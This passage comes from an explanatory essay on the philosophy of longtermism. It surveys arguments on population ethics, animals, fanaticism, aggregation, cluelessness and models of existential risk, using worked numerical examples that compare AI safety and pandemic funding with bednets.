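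The philosopher Jeff McMahan considered a version on which the good in a new life can make up for the bad in that life, but not for somebody else's misery. Mogensen points out that this version implies we ought to bring about the end of all sentient life, or at least make the future population far smaller, because some children will always be born with terrible genetic diseases and nothing could make up for their suffering.

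Mogensen suggests avoiding this conclusion by distinguishing a moral reason's power to justify an act from its power to require one. You may break a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to save a stranger at great risk to yourself. If you have made no promise, you may also stay at home playing video games instead of taking that risk. But you may not break the promise just to play video games. The chance to save the stranger is strong enough to *justify* breaking a promise, but too weak to *require* you to give up an afternoon of video games.

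Perhaps the prospect of new happy lives can also justify an action without making it a duty. In that case, the many happy people to come can make it permissible to let humanity continue, despite the few who will suffer, but nobody has a duty to create happy people. We can, however, have a duty to prevent miserable lives. On this view, the funder may choose the survival project, but only the improvement project could be her duty for the sake of future people.

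Suffering-focused ethics prioritises preventing suffering over creating happiness, and in some versions no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. Longtermists who accept it worry most about *s-risks*, risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything in Earth's history. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance that a surviving civilisation would create 10²⁰ miserable beings, the expected number would be 10¹⁷, a hundred thousand times the trillion miserable people in the original case. A suffering-focused funder would set aside both projects and try to make that outcome less likely.

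A longtermist who cares most about preventing suffering might see no value in survival itself, since only a surviving civilisation could cause suffering on a vast scale. She would still have reasons not to try to end humanity. Most moral views forbid mass killing whatever its benefits, and a failed attempt could leave the world in more dangerous hands. She might work on some of the same problems as other longtermists, such as tyranny and the treatment of digital minds, but she would choose the work that did most to rule out the worst futures. Her priorities depend on estimates of very unlikely outcomes, and these estimates are at least as hard to check as those for extinction.

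### Averages in a crowded universe

Total utilitarianism is *additive*, meaning that each life adds its own amount to the value of the world, however many other lives there are. Average utilitarianism isn't additive, because it ranks outcomes by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives, and this seems to make the size of the future much less important. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, imagine ten billion people with a wellbeing of 1. We can raise them all to 2, or leave them as they are and create new people with a wellbeing of 1.5. The average stays below 1.5 however many new people we create, so an average utilitarian prefers to help the people who already exist.

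The example leaves out everybody else who has ever lived. Tarsney and Thomas use *background population* to mean the beings who exist whatever we choose, and argue that it is enormous. If 100 billion wild mammals have been alive at any one time since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and each lived for ten years, there have been 6.6 × 10¹⁷ of them. Even if they all had brains like those of mice, and we gave them less weight for having fewer neurons and shorter lives, they would be equivalent to about 2.3 × 10¹³ people, more than 2,000 times the present human population.

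A large background population makes average utilitarians give more weight to saving the future, relative to improving present lives. New people with above-average lives then raise the average almost in proportion to their number, because they hardly change the total number of beings. Tarsney and Thomas compare saving a future of 10¹⁷ people, each with a wellbeing of 2, with raising ten billion present people from 1 to 1.5. Without a background population, saving the future is worth about twice as much to an average utilitarian. If there are 10¹³ background beings with an average wellbeing of zero, it is worth about 4,000 times as much, and if there are 10²⁰ of them, about 40 million times.

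Several other non-additive theories, including some that give weight to equality, also behave like additive ones when the background population is large enough. This removes one common reason for thinking that a vast future need not matter much. It doesn't remove the objection from person-affecting views, which leave out possible people for a different reason.

Under average utilitarianism, whether human survival is good depends on how well off other beings are. If most beings who have ever lived were small wild animals with short lives, average wellbeing is probably close to zero, and happy humans would raise it. But if the universe is full of blissful alien civilisations, ordinary human lives would lower the average, which would give average utilitarians a reason to regret our survival.

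An average utilitarian might prefer to take the average only over beings her choices could affect, leaving out the past and distant aliens. Tarsney and Thomas reply that she would then be trying to improve only her part of the world, even when this made the whole worse. They add that most people alive today are also part of the background for most choices, since few choices change how well most of them live. Average utilitarianism already had the odd implication that the lives of prehistoric mice affect how much we ought to spend on preventing nuclear war, so the oddity is an objection to the theory and not to what Tarsney and Thomas prove about it.

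### Counting animals

Longtermists have mostly written about people. In *Longtermism and Animals*, Browning and Veit (2025) argue that counting animals could change which causes come first. They estimate that there are more than 100,000 vertebrates for every human, nearly all of them in the ocean. Each year, farmers raise and kill about 70 billion chickens, 90 billion fish and 1.5 billion pigs. Browning and Veit argue that if large numbers of future people are a reason to care about the long term, even larger numbers of animals are too.

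One reply is that an animal counts for less than a person. Browning and Veit don't insist that interests count equally across species, but with 100,000 vertebrates for every person, humans would matter more in total only if each vertebrate counted for less than a hundred-thousandth of a person. They also think that many farmed animals have lives worse than no life at all. This can matter even to a total utilitarian funder who has no special concern about suffering. If each person in her future ate 100 farmed animals in a lifetime, and each animal's life was worth −0.1, the animals' lives would subtract 10 units per person. The average person's life adds only 9.8 units, so the survival project would make the world worse.

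That example assumes that people keep farming animals as they do now. Browning and Veit accept that plant-based diets or meat grown from cells could end factory farming, though they doubt this will happen without more effort. They also accept that settlers might leave animals behind on Earth, and that humans could then outnumber them. But settlers might farm animals for protein, or build ecosystems on other planets, which would soon contain enormous numbers of animals. Today's ratio is therefore weak evidence about a future in space, but it does show that the value of space settlement could depend on whether settlers bring animals, a choice longtermists seldom discuss.

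The effects on wild animals are even less clear. Because many species produce large numbers of young that die almost at once, some writers conclude that suffering outweighs happiness in nature. Browning and Veit doubt this, although they agree that wild animals suffer a great deal. They want fewer animals with bad lives and more with good ones, which requires knowing which animals have good lives.

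This uncertainty is a reason to change people's attitudes and leave many particular decisions to later generations. Browning, introducing her chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* in *Summary thread* (Tremlett, 2025), writes that the most effective long-term work for animals will probably involve changing values. She thinks it is urgent that values include animals if they may soon become locked in, for example through the design of AI systems. Ending factory farming could also help, since people who depend on it have a motive not to take animals seriously.

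Beckstead doubts that reducing factory farming would do much to shape the far future, and the size of the animal population doesn't resolve that doubt. There is also a case for helping humans first, because people who are secure and well governed may be more willing to help other species. Browning and Veit accept that human-centred projects might still be better, perhaps in most cases, but they want researchers to include animals in the calculation before concluding this.

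### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

So far the funder has ranked her two projects by expected value, but both will almost certainly achieve nothing. Greaves and MacAskill describe a starker choice between saving a thousand lives for sure and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the sure option. Yet someone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let a thousand people die. Under a *fanatical* theory, such a gamble is always worth taking if the prize is large enough.

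Rejecting fanaticism also has an unwelcome consequence, as Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown. They start with a certain benefit and make a series of small changes, each of which cuts the chance of success by 1% of its current level but makes the prize a thousand times larger. Each change looks like an improvement, but after about 2,750 of them the chance of success is roughly one in a trillion. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last must be better than the certain benefit. So anyone who prefers the certain benefit has to say that, at some step, even a vastly larger prize can't make up for a slightly lower chance.

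Greaves and MacAskill doubt that society needs to take fanatical gambles to help the far future. They put the chance that $1 billion of AI work averts a catastrophe at one in 100,000. That is ten times the risk of dying on a 35-mile cycle ride, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a helmet on such a ride. The comparison doesn't carry over to a single donor, whose $10,000 would have a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting the catastrophe if its effect were proportional.

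One way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore any chance below some threshold, such as one in a billion. The donor's $10,000 would then count for nothing, although 100,000 such gifts would make up the $1 billion that society has good reason to spend. If every donor followed the rule, the work would not get done. The threshold makes more sense if it applies to what donors can achieve as a group, but then somebody has to decide who belongs to the group.

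A threshold could also shrink the future that a longtermist takes into account. Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate rests on a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System. Someone who ignored that chance would be left with their restricted estimate, on which only AI work clearly beats bednets. The threshold makes no difference to someone who thinks space settlement has a 1% chance.

A risk-averse funder cares more about avoiding the worst outcomes than about achieving the best ones. If extinction is the worst that could happen, this strengthens the case for preventing it, as Greaves and MacAskill say. But some futures might be worse than extinction. Suppose extinction is worth 0, and survival has a 90% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 10% chance of leading to one worth −100. The expected value of survival is 80, but if the funder gives losses ten times as much weight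 as gains, it is worth 90 − 100, or −10, and she would no longer want to make survival more likely. Moving one percentage point of probability from the terrible future to the good one would still be worth 11 to her. Strong risk aversion can therefore give someone who values happiness as much as anyone the same priorities as a suffering-focused longtermist.

This assumes that she dislikes risk in how the world turns out. She might instead dislike the risk that her own money makes no difference. That would make bednets more attractive, because enough of them will almost certainly save somebody. But it seems self-centred to leave the world in greater danger to be surer of having personally helped.

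### From better to obligatory

Suppose the funder has worked out which project is better. Greaves and MacAskill argue that she ought to choose it because so much good is at stake. Their argument relies on what Mogensen calls the *Stakes Principle*, that high enough stakes outweigh personal interests and most moral constraints.

Mogensen rejects the principle, partly because of a well-known case from T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. We can rescue him only by interrupting a World Cup match that has an hour left. Many people think we should rescue him no matter how many viewers this annoys, even though each viewer's enjoyment has some value and, with enough viewers, the total at stake can be as large as we like.

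A defender of the principle could reply that rescuing Jones is always the better outcome, but Mogensen argues against this with another series of small steps. It would be better to spare a large crowd pain slightly milder than Jones's than to spare Jones, better still to spare a much larger crowd something slightly milder again, and so on down to the annoyance of missing a match. If each outcome is better than the one before, then sparing enough viewers that annoyance must be better than sparing Jones. The same steps don't show that we ought to leave him there, because "ought" doesn't carry over from one pair of options to the next as "better" does.

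Mogensen doesn't think this case settles the argument about longtermism, and puts more weight on Hiroko's. It would be better for her to wait a year, but is she obliged to? If she could only have a blind child or no child, either choice would be permissible, and the same is true if she could only have a sighted child or no child. Anyone who says she must not have a blind child when she could have a sighted one has to explain where this duty comes from. It can't come merely from one outcome being better, since having a happy child may also be better than having none, and she has no duty to have one.

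The stakes in Hiroko's case are small, but Mogensen argues that they could grow. If she is permitted to conceive without waiting once, she is permitted to do so each time she faces the same choice, and to decide in advance to do so every time. With enough repetitions, an enormous amount of wellbeing is at stake, and she still has no duty to choose the better plan. This step is open to doubt, because a person may be free to ignore any one appeal for charity without being free to ignore every appeal for the rest of her life.

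Mogensen adds that making typical improvements to the far future is even less like a duty than Hiroko's waiting to conceive. Future people will probably be richer and healthier than we are, so most improvements would cause people with even better lives to exist instead of people with good lives. Few people think that parents must delay conception to have a child with unusually sharp eyesight.

Greaves and MacAskill respond to this objection with the example of climate change. Most of the expected damage will fall on people who are not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are. If we had no duty to improve lives whose existence depends on our choices, concern for wellbeing would give us little or no duty to prevent that damage, which they think is clearly wrong. This is a good reply to people who deny any such duty. It is less effective against Mogensen's view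 that miserable lives can create duties while happy ones cannot, because climate change could cause great misery. On that view, a society might have a duty to prevent a permanent and brutal dictatorship, but no duty to make a pleasant future much better.

### Adding up small claims

The Jones case raises a wider question about *aggregation*, or adding up benefits to different people. *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?* identifies aggregation as a central assumption of longtermism, since the number of future people matters only if we can add up what is at stake for each of them. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, tests the assumption with the case of Arthur, a philanthropist who can pay either for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or for AI research that lowers a country's risk of a fatal catastrophe from ten to five in ten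 million. The country has 100 million people, so the research saves 50 lives in expectation.

A strict opponent of aggregation compares people's claims one at a time. Each patient stands to gain an almost certain rescue from death, while each citizen stands to gain only a five-in-ten-million chance of rescue, so no single citizen's claim comes close to a patient's. On this view, Arthur should treat the patients.

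Some philosophers instead consider the claim of whoever would actually die. This often makes statistical lives count for more. If the 100 million people faced separate risks, the research would almost certainly save somebody, and that person would have a strong claim. But if the catastrophe would kill everyone or no one, there is only a five-in-ten-million chance that the research saves anybody. Curran argues that claims from future people are extremely weak on either approach. If so, choosing the long-term project may be wrong, and not merely optional. In a related chapter, *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran concludes that longtermism is largely incompatible with contractualism, a theory that judges acts by whether we can justify them to each individual.

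Most philosophers who limit aggregation do so only partially. They would save ten people from losing the use of their limbs before saving one person from death, because the harms are similar enough to compare, but they would not let someone die to cure any number of headaches. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, argues that longtermism conflicts even with these moderate views, and that preventing extinction is an especially clear example. Preventing extinction gives each possible person a tiny chance of existing, and Heikkinen finds it plausible that existence is a smaller benefit than escaping extreme poverty.

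Heikkinen responds to Greaves and MacAskill's wartime example, and to a similar one about voting, by arguing that on a partial view small benefits matter unless they compete with much larger ones. You may have a duty to vote, but not if you have to leave someone to die on the way to the polling station. The funder faces this kind of conflict when she could save patients with the same money.

She could respond by focusing on the worst possible futures, where each victim would have as strong a claim as anyone alive today. Heikkinen suggests that partial aggregation might therefore push longtermists towards s-risks, but warns that the chance of helping any particular victim would still be tiny. He thinks longtermists would do better to argue against limits on aggregation than to adapt to them.

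There are some good arguments against the strict view that the certain rescue of one person always takes priority over small chances of saving others. On that view, we would have to treat one dying patient before vaccinating a whole population, even if the vaccine would save millions. Mogensen calls this extremely implausible. The view would also put any certain rescue ahead of handing out bednets, since each net only slightly lowers a child's risk of dying.

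The philosopher Johann Frick avoids these results by treating the strongest individual claim as only one of the things that make an act right or wrong. A big enough difference in the total amount of good can then outweigh it, and Heikkinen accepts that on this view the present option wins only when the long-term one is not overwhelmingly better in expectation. Someone who agreed with Frick could treat the patients in Curran's case, even though research would save five times as many people, and still fund AI safety if she believed Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that it does at least 4,000 times as much good as bednets.

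## Can far-future effects be predicted well enough to rank causes?

The estimate that AI safety does thousands of times as much good as bednets assumes that we can at least roughly predict a donation's effects over thousands of years. Research on forecasting gives little support for that assumption. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, notes that expert forecasts of politics and economics often do little better than chance, and that forecasts get less accurate as they look further ahead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of expert predictions fell towards chance within about five years, but remained above chance. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts looking more than a century ahead that could be used to measure accuracy at that range.

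Longtermists answer that they only need to change the odds of a persistent state, such as extinction. This answer fails if a donor can't tell whether her project makes that state more or less likely. It also fails if the difference she makes soon disappears, or if humanity survives one danger but dies from the next.

### Unknown effects that cancel, and some that don't

Almost any act changes who will live in the future. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves imagines stopping to help an old lady across the road. Stopping also delays other people on the way home, and a few seconds can change which child a couple conceives. That child and their descendants will do things that would not otherwise have been done.

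The good and bad unforeseen effects of helping the old lady probably won't balance out. If someone tosses a coin repeatedly and moves one step forward for heads and one step back for tails, she will on average be about 8 steps from her starting point after 100 tosses, and about 80 steps away after 10,000. The unforeseen effects will likewise probably add up to something much bigger than the help itself, though nobody can say whether it will be good or bad.

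The unforeseeable effects cancel in expected value. Helping an old lady might lead to the birth of a dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past her, and the two stories are equally plausible. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and thinks it harmless. The philosopher James Lenman objected that such reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, that people should give equal probability to possibilities they have no reason to distinguish. The principle can lead to contradictions. If you know nothing about a book's color, it seems to give "red" a probability of one half when the alternative is "not red", but a much lower one when the alternatives are blue, green, yellow and so on. Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle, and that some restricted version must be right, since medical statistics depends on similar reasoning.

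*Complex cluelessness* is harder to dismiss. It arises when there are specific reasons to think one option will have better long-run effects, different reasons to think another will, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves uses bednets as an example. Saving children's lives may enlarge the population, or parents may respond by having fewer children. A larger population could damage the environment, but it could also produce more inventors. Foreign-funded health care might weaken the pressure on governments to provide their own. Because these arguments rest on different considerations, we can't assume that they cancel out.

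Small effects of this kind could outweigh the lives bednets save. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, raising the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would reduce the expected number of future lives by 10,000. No study of bednets could detect an effect that small or determine whether it raised or lowered the risk.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between harmless and troubling cases of cluelessness fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

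### When probabilities come as a range

The usual advice under uncertainty is to assign each possibility a probability and choose the option with the highest expected value. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, calls this the naive response, because the evidence often doesn't support any particular number. One alternative is to use *imprecise probabilities*, which represent a person's beliefs by a set containing every probability that her evidence leaves reasonable.

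Suppose a donor can support either a pandemic fund, which would lower the risk of extinction by 2 in a billion, or a campaign to pause AI development. The campaign would lower the risk by 10 in a billion if it went well, but raise it by the same amount if it went badly, for instance by driving development into secret military projects. Her evidence supports any probability of success between 40% and 70%.

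| Chance that the campaign goes well | Expected reduction from the fund (per billion) | Expected reduction from the campaign (per billion) | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 | −2 | Fund |
| 60% | 2 | 2 | Equal |
| 70% | 2 | 4 | Campaign |

She can't rank the two, but they aren't tied, because a small improvement to one option would break a tie. If the fund lowered the risk by 2.5 in a billion instead of 2, it would still be worse than the campaign at 70%, and she still couldn't rank them.

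Mogensen considers the *maximality rule*, which permits an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value at every probability in the donor's range. Under this rule the donor may choose either project, but she may not do nothing, because the fund has a higher expected value than doing nothing at every probability in her range. If the fund might also do harm, perhaps by publishing research that helped somebody build a pathogen, and her range of probabilities for that harm were wide enough, she could no longer rank even the fund above doing nothing.

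Under a more cautious rule, she would judge each option by its lowest expected value and choose the fund, whose minimum is 2 rather than −2. Mogensen thinks this rule is too pessimistic to be a requirement of rationality. But the philosopher Adam Elga pointed out that the maximality rule has a problem too, because it permits people to turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose one bet pays $15 if it rains and costs $10 if it doesn't, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Yet the rule permits someone whose probability of rain ranges from 30% to 70% to turn down each bet in succession, since each has a negative expected value somewhere in that range. Mogensen claims only that the maximality rule is too plausible to rule out, not that it is correct.

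### Is existential risk an exception?

Mogensen's main example compares bednets with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends an average of about $7,500 to grant the wish of a critically ill child. He argues that someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the bednets, because long-run effects dominate the expected value of both options and nobody can estimate those effects. He expects similar results for work on extinction, because there is no good evidence that such work achieves its ultimate aims and no prospect of getting any. He offers this as a reason for scepticism rather than a proof. He is inclined to believe the usual recommendations of effective altruists, but can't find a decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty.

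Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any plausible amount of imprecision in probabilities would undermine their case for strong longtermism. They don't think a reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which AI safety work saves only 0.001 lives per $100, a twenty-fifth of their benchmark for bednets. They concede that this is less clear than the claim that 0.001 would be an unreasonable best guess.

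This reply addresses the worry that AI work might achieve very little, but a more serious worry is that it might do harm. A safety technique could speed up the adoption of AI products by making them more reliable, or help a ruler control the systems he uses to seize power. Someone who gives these possibilities enough weight will have a range of estimates that includes negative numbers, however large the positive ones are. It is much harder to think of ways the asteroid survey could do harm, except that technology for deflecting asteroids might be dangerous. Cluelessness is therefore a much bigger problem for work on some existential risks than on others.

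Greaves is unsure how serious the problem is. Choosing a career, having children or giving up caffeine can also involve strong arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, yet most people use their judgement and decide. Greaves suggests that paralysis in such cases is closer to an illness than to a rational response, and that donors' discomfort might be too. The comparison is reassuring about the discomfort, but it doesn't show that donors can judge effects over the next million years well, because they can't check the results as someone who gives up caffeine can within weeks.

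*Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) treats the problem as one of fragile beliefs, meaning best guesses that new evidence could easily change. The donor can still have a precise probability. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the pause campaign's true chance of success is 40% or 70%. Her best guess is then 55%, which makes the campaign worth 1 and the fund 2, so she should choose the fund. But if she could learn through research which figure was right, she would choose the fund at 40% and the campaign at 70%, for an average of 3. The research would therefore add 1, half the value of the fund. Fragile beliefs are thus a reason to investigate before spending, at least where somebody could do the research in time.

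### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Recent critics have taken the case for cluelessness further. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues that rational people need not always have determinate beliefs. If our estimates of long-run effects ought to be severely indeterminate, we may have no reason to consider most interventions good, bad or exactly neutral in expectation for the far future. In 2025 Jim Buhler posted *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal cluelessness*, which argues that even Mogensen understates how little we know, because he leaves out things about which we should arguably be especially clueless.

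One source of this ignorance is *unawareness*, the inability to give a probability to something one has never thought of. Tarsney points out that most of the existential risks people worry about now were unimaginable a century ago. A careful analyst in 1926 could have given wide probability ranges to war, famine and asteroids and still left out engineered pathogens and misaligned AI. In a 2025 series of posts on unawareness, Anthony DiGiovanni argues for using sets of probabilities and chooses between actions with the maximality rule.

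A longtermist might reply that possibilities nobody has imagined are as likely to favour a project as to count against it, so they cancel out, like the unknown effects of helping the old lady. This is plausible for surprises unrelated to the project, but less so when the project gives a government new powers or speeds up a technology. New powers and technologies have repeatedly been used in ways their inventors did not foresee, and there is no reason to expect the good and bad uses to balance. The argument from unawareness is therefore weaker against narrow projects such as an asteroid survey than against attempts to steer a whole society.

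### How fast do effects fade?

Even a donor who knows that her project helps has to ask how long it will go on making a difference. Tarsney examines this question with a model that allows precise probabilities, adds up everyone's wellbeing and ranks options by expected value, so that only doubts about prediction can count against longtermism. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. A public health programme yields 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs, or years of healthy life), and he uses that amount as his unit of value. The longtermist project tries to make it more likely that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now. In a slightly simplified form, its value is:

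value = p × ∫₀ᵀ [vₑ + vₛ × n(st)] × e^(−rt) dt

- p is the increase in the chance that a civilisation exists at the start of the far future, which Tarsney sets a thousand years from now.
- vₑ is the value that civilisation produces on Earth each year, and vₛ is the value it produces each year around each star it has settled.
- n(st) is the number of stars within reach after t years if settlers travel at speed s.
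- r is the rate of events per year that would make the project irrelevant.
- T is the time when the last stars burn out, about 10¹⁴ years from now.

The term e^(−rt) is the chance that no event has cancelled the project's effect by time t. Some of these events are later catastrophes that destroy civilisation whether or not the project succeeded. Others are the arrival of replacements, such as a new intelligent species or settlers from another part of the universe, that would have taken humanity's place if it had died out. If r is 1 in 10,000 per year, the project has a 37% chance of still mattering after 10,000 years. The volume of space that humanity can reach grows with the cube of time, so later periods matter more until the decline in e^(−rt) outweighs that growth.

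Tarsney deliberately chooses numbers unfavourable to longtermism. To estimate p, he assumes that if everyone worked only on survival for a thousand years, they would raise humanity's chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He assumes that Earth produces as much value as it does today, that each settled star supports 300 million people on average, and that settlers travel at a tenth of the speed of light. He also calculates the result for a civilisation that never leaves the solar system and lasts at most 500 million years. In the table, any figure above 1 means the longtermist project beats public health.

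| Irrelevance events per year (r) | Value if humanity settles space | Value if it never does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |

The project wins in the first case if r is below about 1 in 7,400 per year, or roughly 1.3% per century. If humanity stays in the solar system, r must be below about 1 in 83 million per year. Tarsney considers this second threshold extremely demanding, since the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth may alone exceed it.

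The second threshold depends heavily on p. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 million on AI lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100 million, half a million times more than Tarsney assumes. With this figure, his model's threshold for a civilisation that stays near the Sun rises to 0.6% per year, or about 45% per century. With their pandemic figures, it is about 1 in 9,000 per century. The difference comes almost entirely from a guess about how much AI spending can achieve. On these figures, the case for AI work would hold even if its effects faded considerably, while the case for pandemic spending would need a very stable future or a larger one.

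### What depends on small chances?

Nobody knows r, so Tarsney also considers people who spread their credence over several values. He suggests that anyone should give at least a 1 in 1,000 chance to humanity settling space if it survives the next thousand years, and at least a 1 in 1,000 chance to r then being no higher than 1 in a million per year. Together these give a one-in-a-million chance that the project is worth 47 million units. Its expected value is then 47 units, which easily beats public health. If one also gives small chances to faster travel and to computers around each star that support vast numbers of happy minds, the expected value rises to at least 160 billion units.

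Those results rely on very improbable success. The donor's $1 million has a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making a difference, and in the first calculation most of the value comes from futures with a one-in-a-million probability. The chance of the large payoff is therefore about one in fifty quintillion, so anyone who rejects fanaticism has reason to reject the conclusion. Someone who thinks that $1 million improves the chance of survival by 1 in 10 million, and that a large and stable future is more likely than not, reaches the same conclusion without such tiny probabilities.

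Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism survives but may depend either on uncertain empirical claims or on a tolerance for tiny probabilities. The case relies heavily on space settlement, though it may not require cosmic timescales. If r, the annual rate of events that would cancel the project's effect, is 1 in 100,000, then 99% of the project's value arrives within about a million years. It would then be reasonable to care about the next million years without planning for the next trillion.

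His model also affects how longtermist causes compare. Most reforms of institutions or values are easier to reverse than extinction, and easier for somebody else to achieve later, so their r is probably higher than that of survival. In the table, raising r from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 divides the value by about a hundred million if humanity settles space. A reform would have to make up that factor by being cheaper, more likely to succeed or more important. But if AI can lock in values, their r could be as low as that of survival, which would remove this disadvantage.

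Tarsney's model leaves out another way for effects to fade. A civilisation might last for millions of years while drifting between good and bad governments and moral codes. Saving it would have a lasting effect, but the good and bad periods could offset each other, leaving the expected value of saving it close to zero. Tarsney thinks this possibility deserves investigation, though he doubts that the good and bad would balance so exactly.

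### One danger after another

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that, across a range of assumptions, reducing existential risk is much less valuable if the risk is high. People who think the risk is high usually take this as a reason to spend more on reducing it.

The basic calculation is short. Let each century that humanity survives be worth 1, and let the risk of extinction be r in every century. (Here r is a rate per century and covers only catastrophes.) The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected number of centuries is:

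(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r) ÷ r

This is one less than 1/r, which gives the four centuries mentioned earlier for a risk of 20%.

Now suppose that somebody removes all of this century's risk but can't affect any later one. Humanity is certain to survive this century, and its chances after that are the same as before:

1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + … = 1 ÷ r

The difference between the two sums is exactly 1. Removing all of this century's risk therefore gains one century, whether the risk was 20% or 1%, and removing a tenth of it gains a tenth of a century. Lowering the risk by one percentage point gains less when the total is higher, since it adds a whole century if the total was 1% but only a twentieth of a century if it was 20%.

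Suppose each century contains ten billion lives and humanity faces a constant existential risk of 20% per century. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety would then save about 500,000 lives in expectation, compared with 250,000 if the money went to bednets. That is an advantage of a factor of two instead of thousands, and a slightly more pessimistic guess about the effectiveness of AI safety work would put bednets ahead. If the risk were 1% per century, the same spending on AI safety would save ten million lives in expectation.

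### The time of perils

The payoff is large again if the time of perils hypothesis is right and the risk will soon drop to a permanently low level. The table shows the value of removing a 20% risk this century, given different levels of risk in each later century.

| Risk in each later century | Expected centuries if we survive this one, including this one | Gain from removing this century's risk |
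|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 1 century |
| 1% | 100 | 20 centuries |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 centuries |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 200,000 centuries |

Removing this century's existential risk gains a great deal only if the risk in later centuries soon falls very low. If the risk stayed at 20% per century for another ten centuries before dropping to one in a million, removing this century's risk would add about 21,000 centuries to humanity's expected future. If it stayed at 20% for another fifty, the gain would be only about four centuries, because humanity would almost certainly die out before the risk fell.

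*High risk, low reward* concludes that the time of perils hypothesis is not well supported. Tarsney calls it plausible but highly speculative. He argues that settling other planets would clearly protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but that these are minor risks compared with engineered pathogens or hostile AI, which could follow people into space. He adds that new technology may keep creating unforeseen dangers. But he also thinks that surviving the next thousand years would be some evidence that the threats were not extremely severe.

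A longtermist can reply to Thorstad that removing this century's 20% risk is worth about 2,000 centuries in expectation if there is even a 1% chance that the risk falls to one in a million per century afterwards. This possibility would add less than one century only if its chance were below about 1 in 200,000. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, makes a similar point by citing Beckstead's view that assigning a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years would be overconfident.

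That reply is strong, but it commits longtermists to more than it seems to. At a constant risk of 1% per century, the probability of surviving a billion years is a decimal point followed by more than 43,000 zeros. So anyone who gives such survival a reasonable chance must also give a reasonable chance to the risk falling to a tiny fraction of that level and staying there. Humanity has never been that safe from its own technology, and the evidence Beckstead has in mind is mainly our ignorance of what future people will do. That ignorance is a good reason not to rule out lasting safety, but it gives little support for any particular probability. Someone with imprecise probabilities might include both 1% and one in a million in her set of probabilities for lasting safety, and could not then say whether reducing risk is astronomically valuable or only somewhat valuable.

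According to the same critique, the level of risk is also open to question. The economist Nicholas Stern used an annual extinction risk of 0.1%, which Yew-Kwang Ng thought at least ten times too high. At 0.1% a year humanity can expect about 1,000 more years, and at 0.01% about 10,000. If the two figures are equally likely to be right, the average is 5,500 years, which is 5.5 times the pessimistic estimate and just over half the optimistic one. This longer expected future makes preventing any particular catastrophe more valuable, but it is still far short of millions of years.

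Thorstad has since applied his doubts to particular calculations in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), the published version of the paper that criticised Bostrom's billion-year sum. He argues that correcting three common mistakes lowers the value of reducing existential risk well below leading estimates, perhaps far enough to threaten the case for reducing it. According to an online *Summary* of the earlier version, leading models leave out morally relevant quantities, which leads people to argue about the wrong things. For example, whether the galaxy could hold 10³⁶ or 10⁴⁵ people hardly matters if humanity is unlikely to last another thousand years.

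*High risk, low reward* suggests that high continuing risk would also reduce the need to discount future wellbeing merely because it is later. Economists sometimes discount it this way to stop the distant future from overwhelming the present, but if humanity probably won't survive that long, the distant future already counts for less in expected value.

### False, or unable to choose?

Existential risk in later centuries is a serious threat to longtermism, but it does little to change the ranking of longtermist causes. Suppose that this century's risk is 20%. One project would lower that risk by a hundredth of its value, to 19.8%, while another would make every century that humanity survives 1% better. If the risk stays at 20% in later centuries, the first project gains the equivalent of 0.01 centuries and the second 0.04. If the risk falls to one in a million per century after this one,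 the gains are about 2,000 and 8,000. The second project is four times as valuable in both cases, provided its effects last as long as civilisation does.

Projects with delayed benefits lose more. If it takes another ten centuries to settle space and the risk stays at 20% per century, humanity has only about an 11% chance of getting there. Work that lowers the risk in every century does relatively well. Halving a constant risk from 20% to 10% would raise the expected future from four centuries to nine. Making the present century perfectly safe would add just one century. Institutions that keep dangerous technology under control might lower the risk in every century, but only if they last, so they are exposed to the fading that Tarsney describes.

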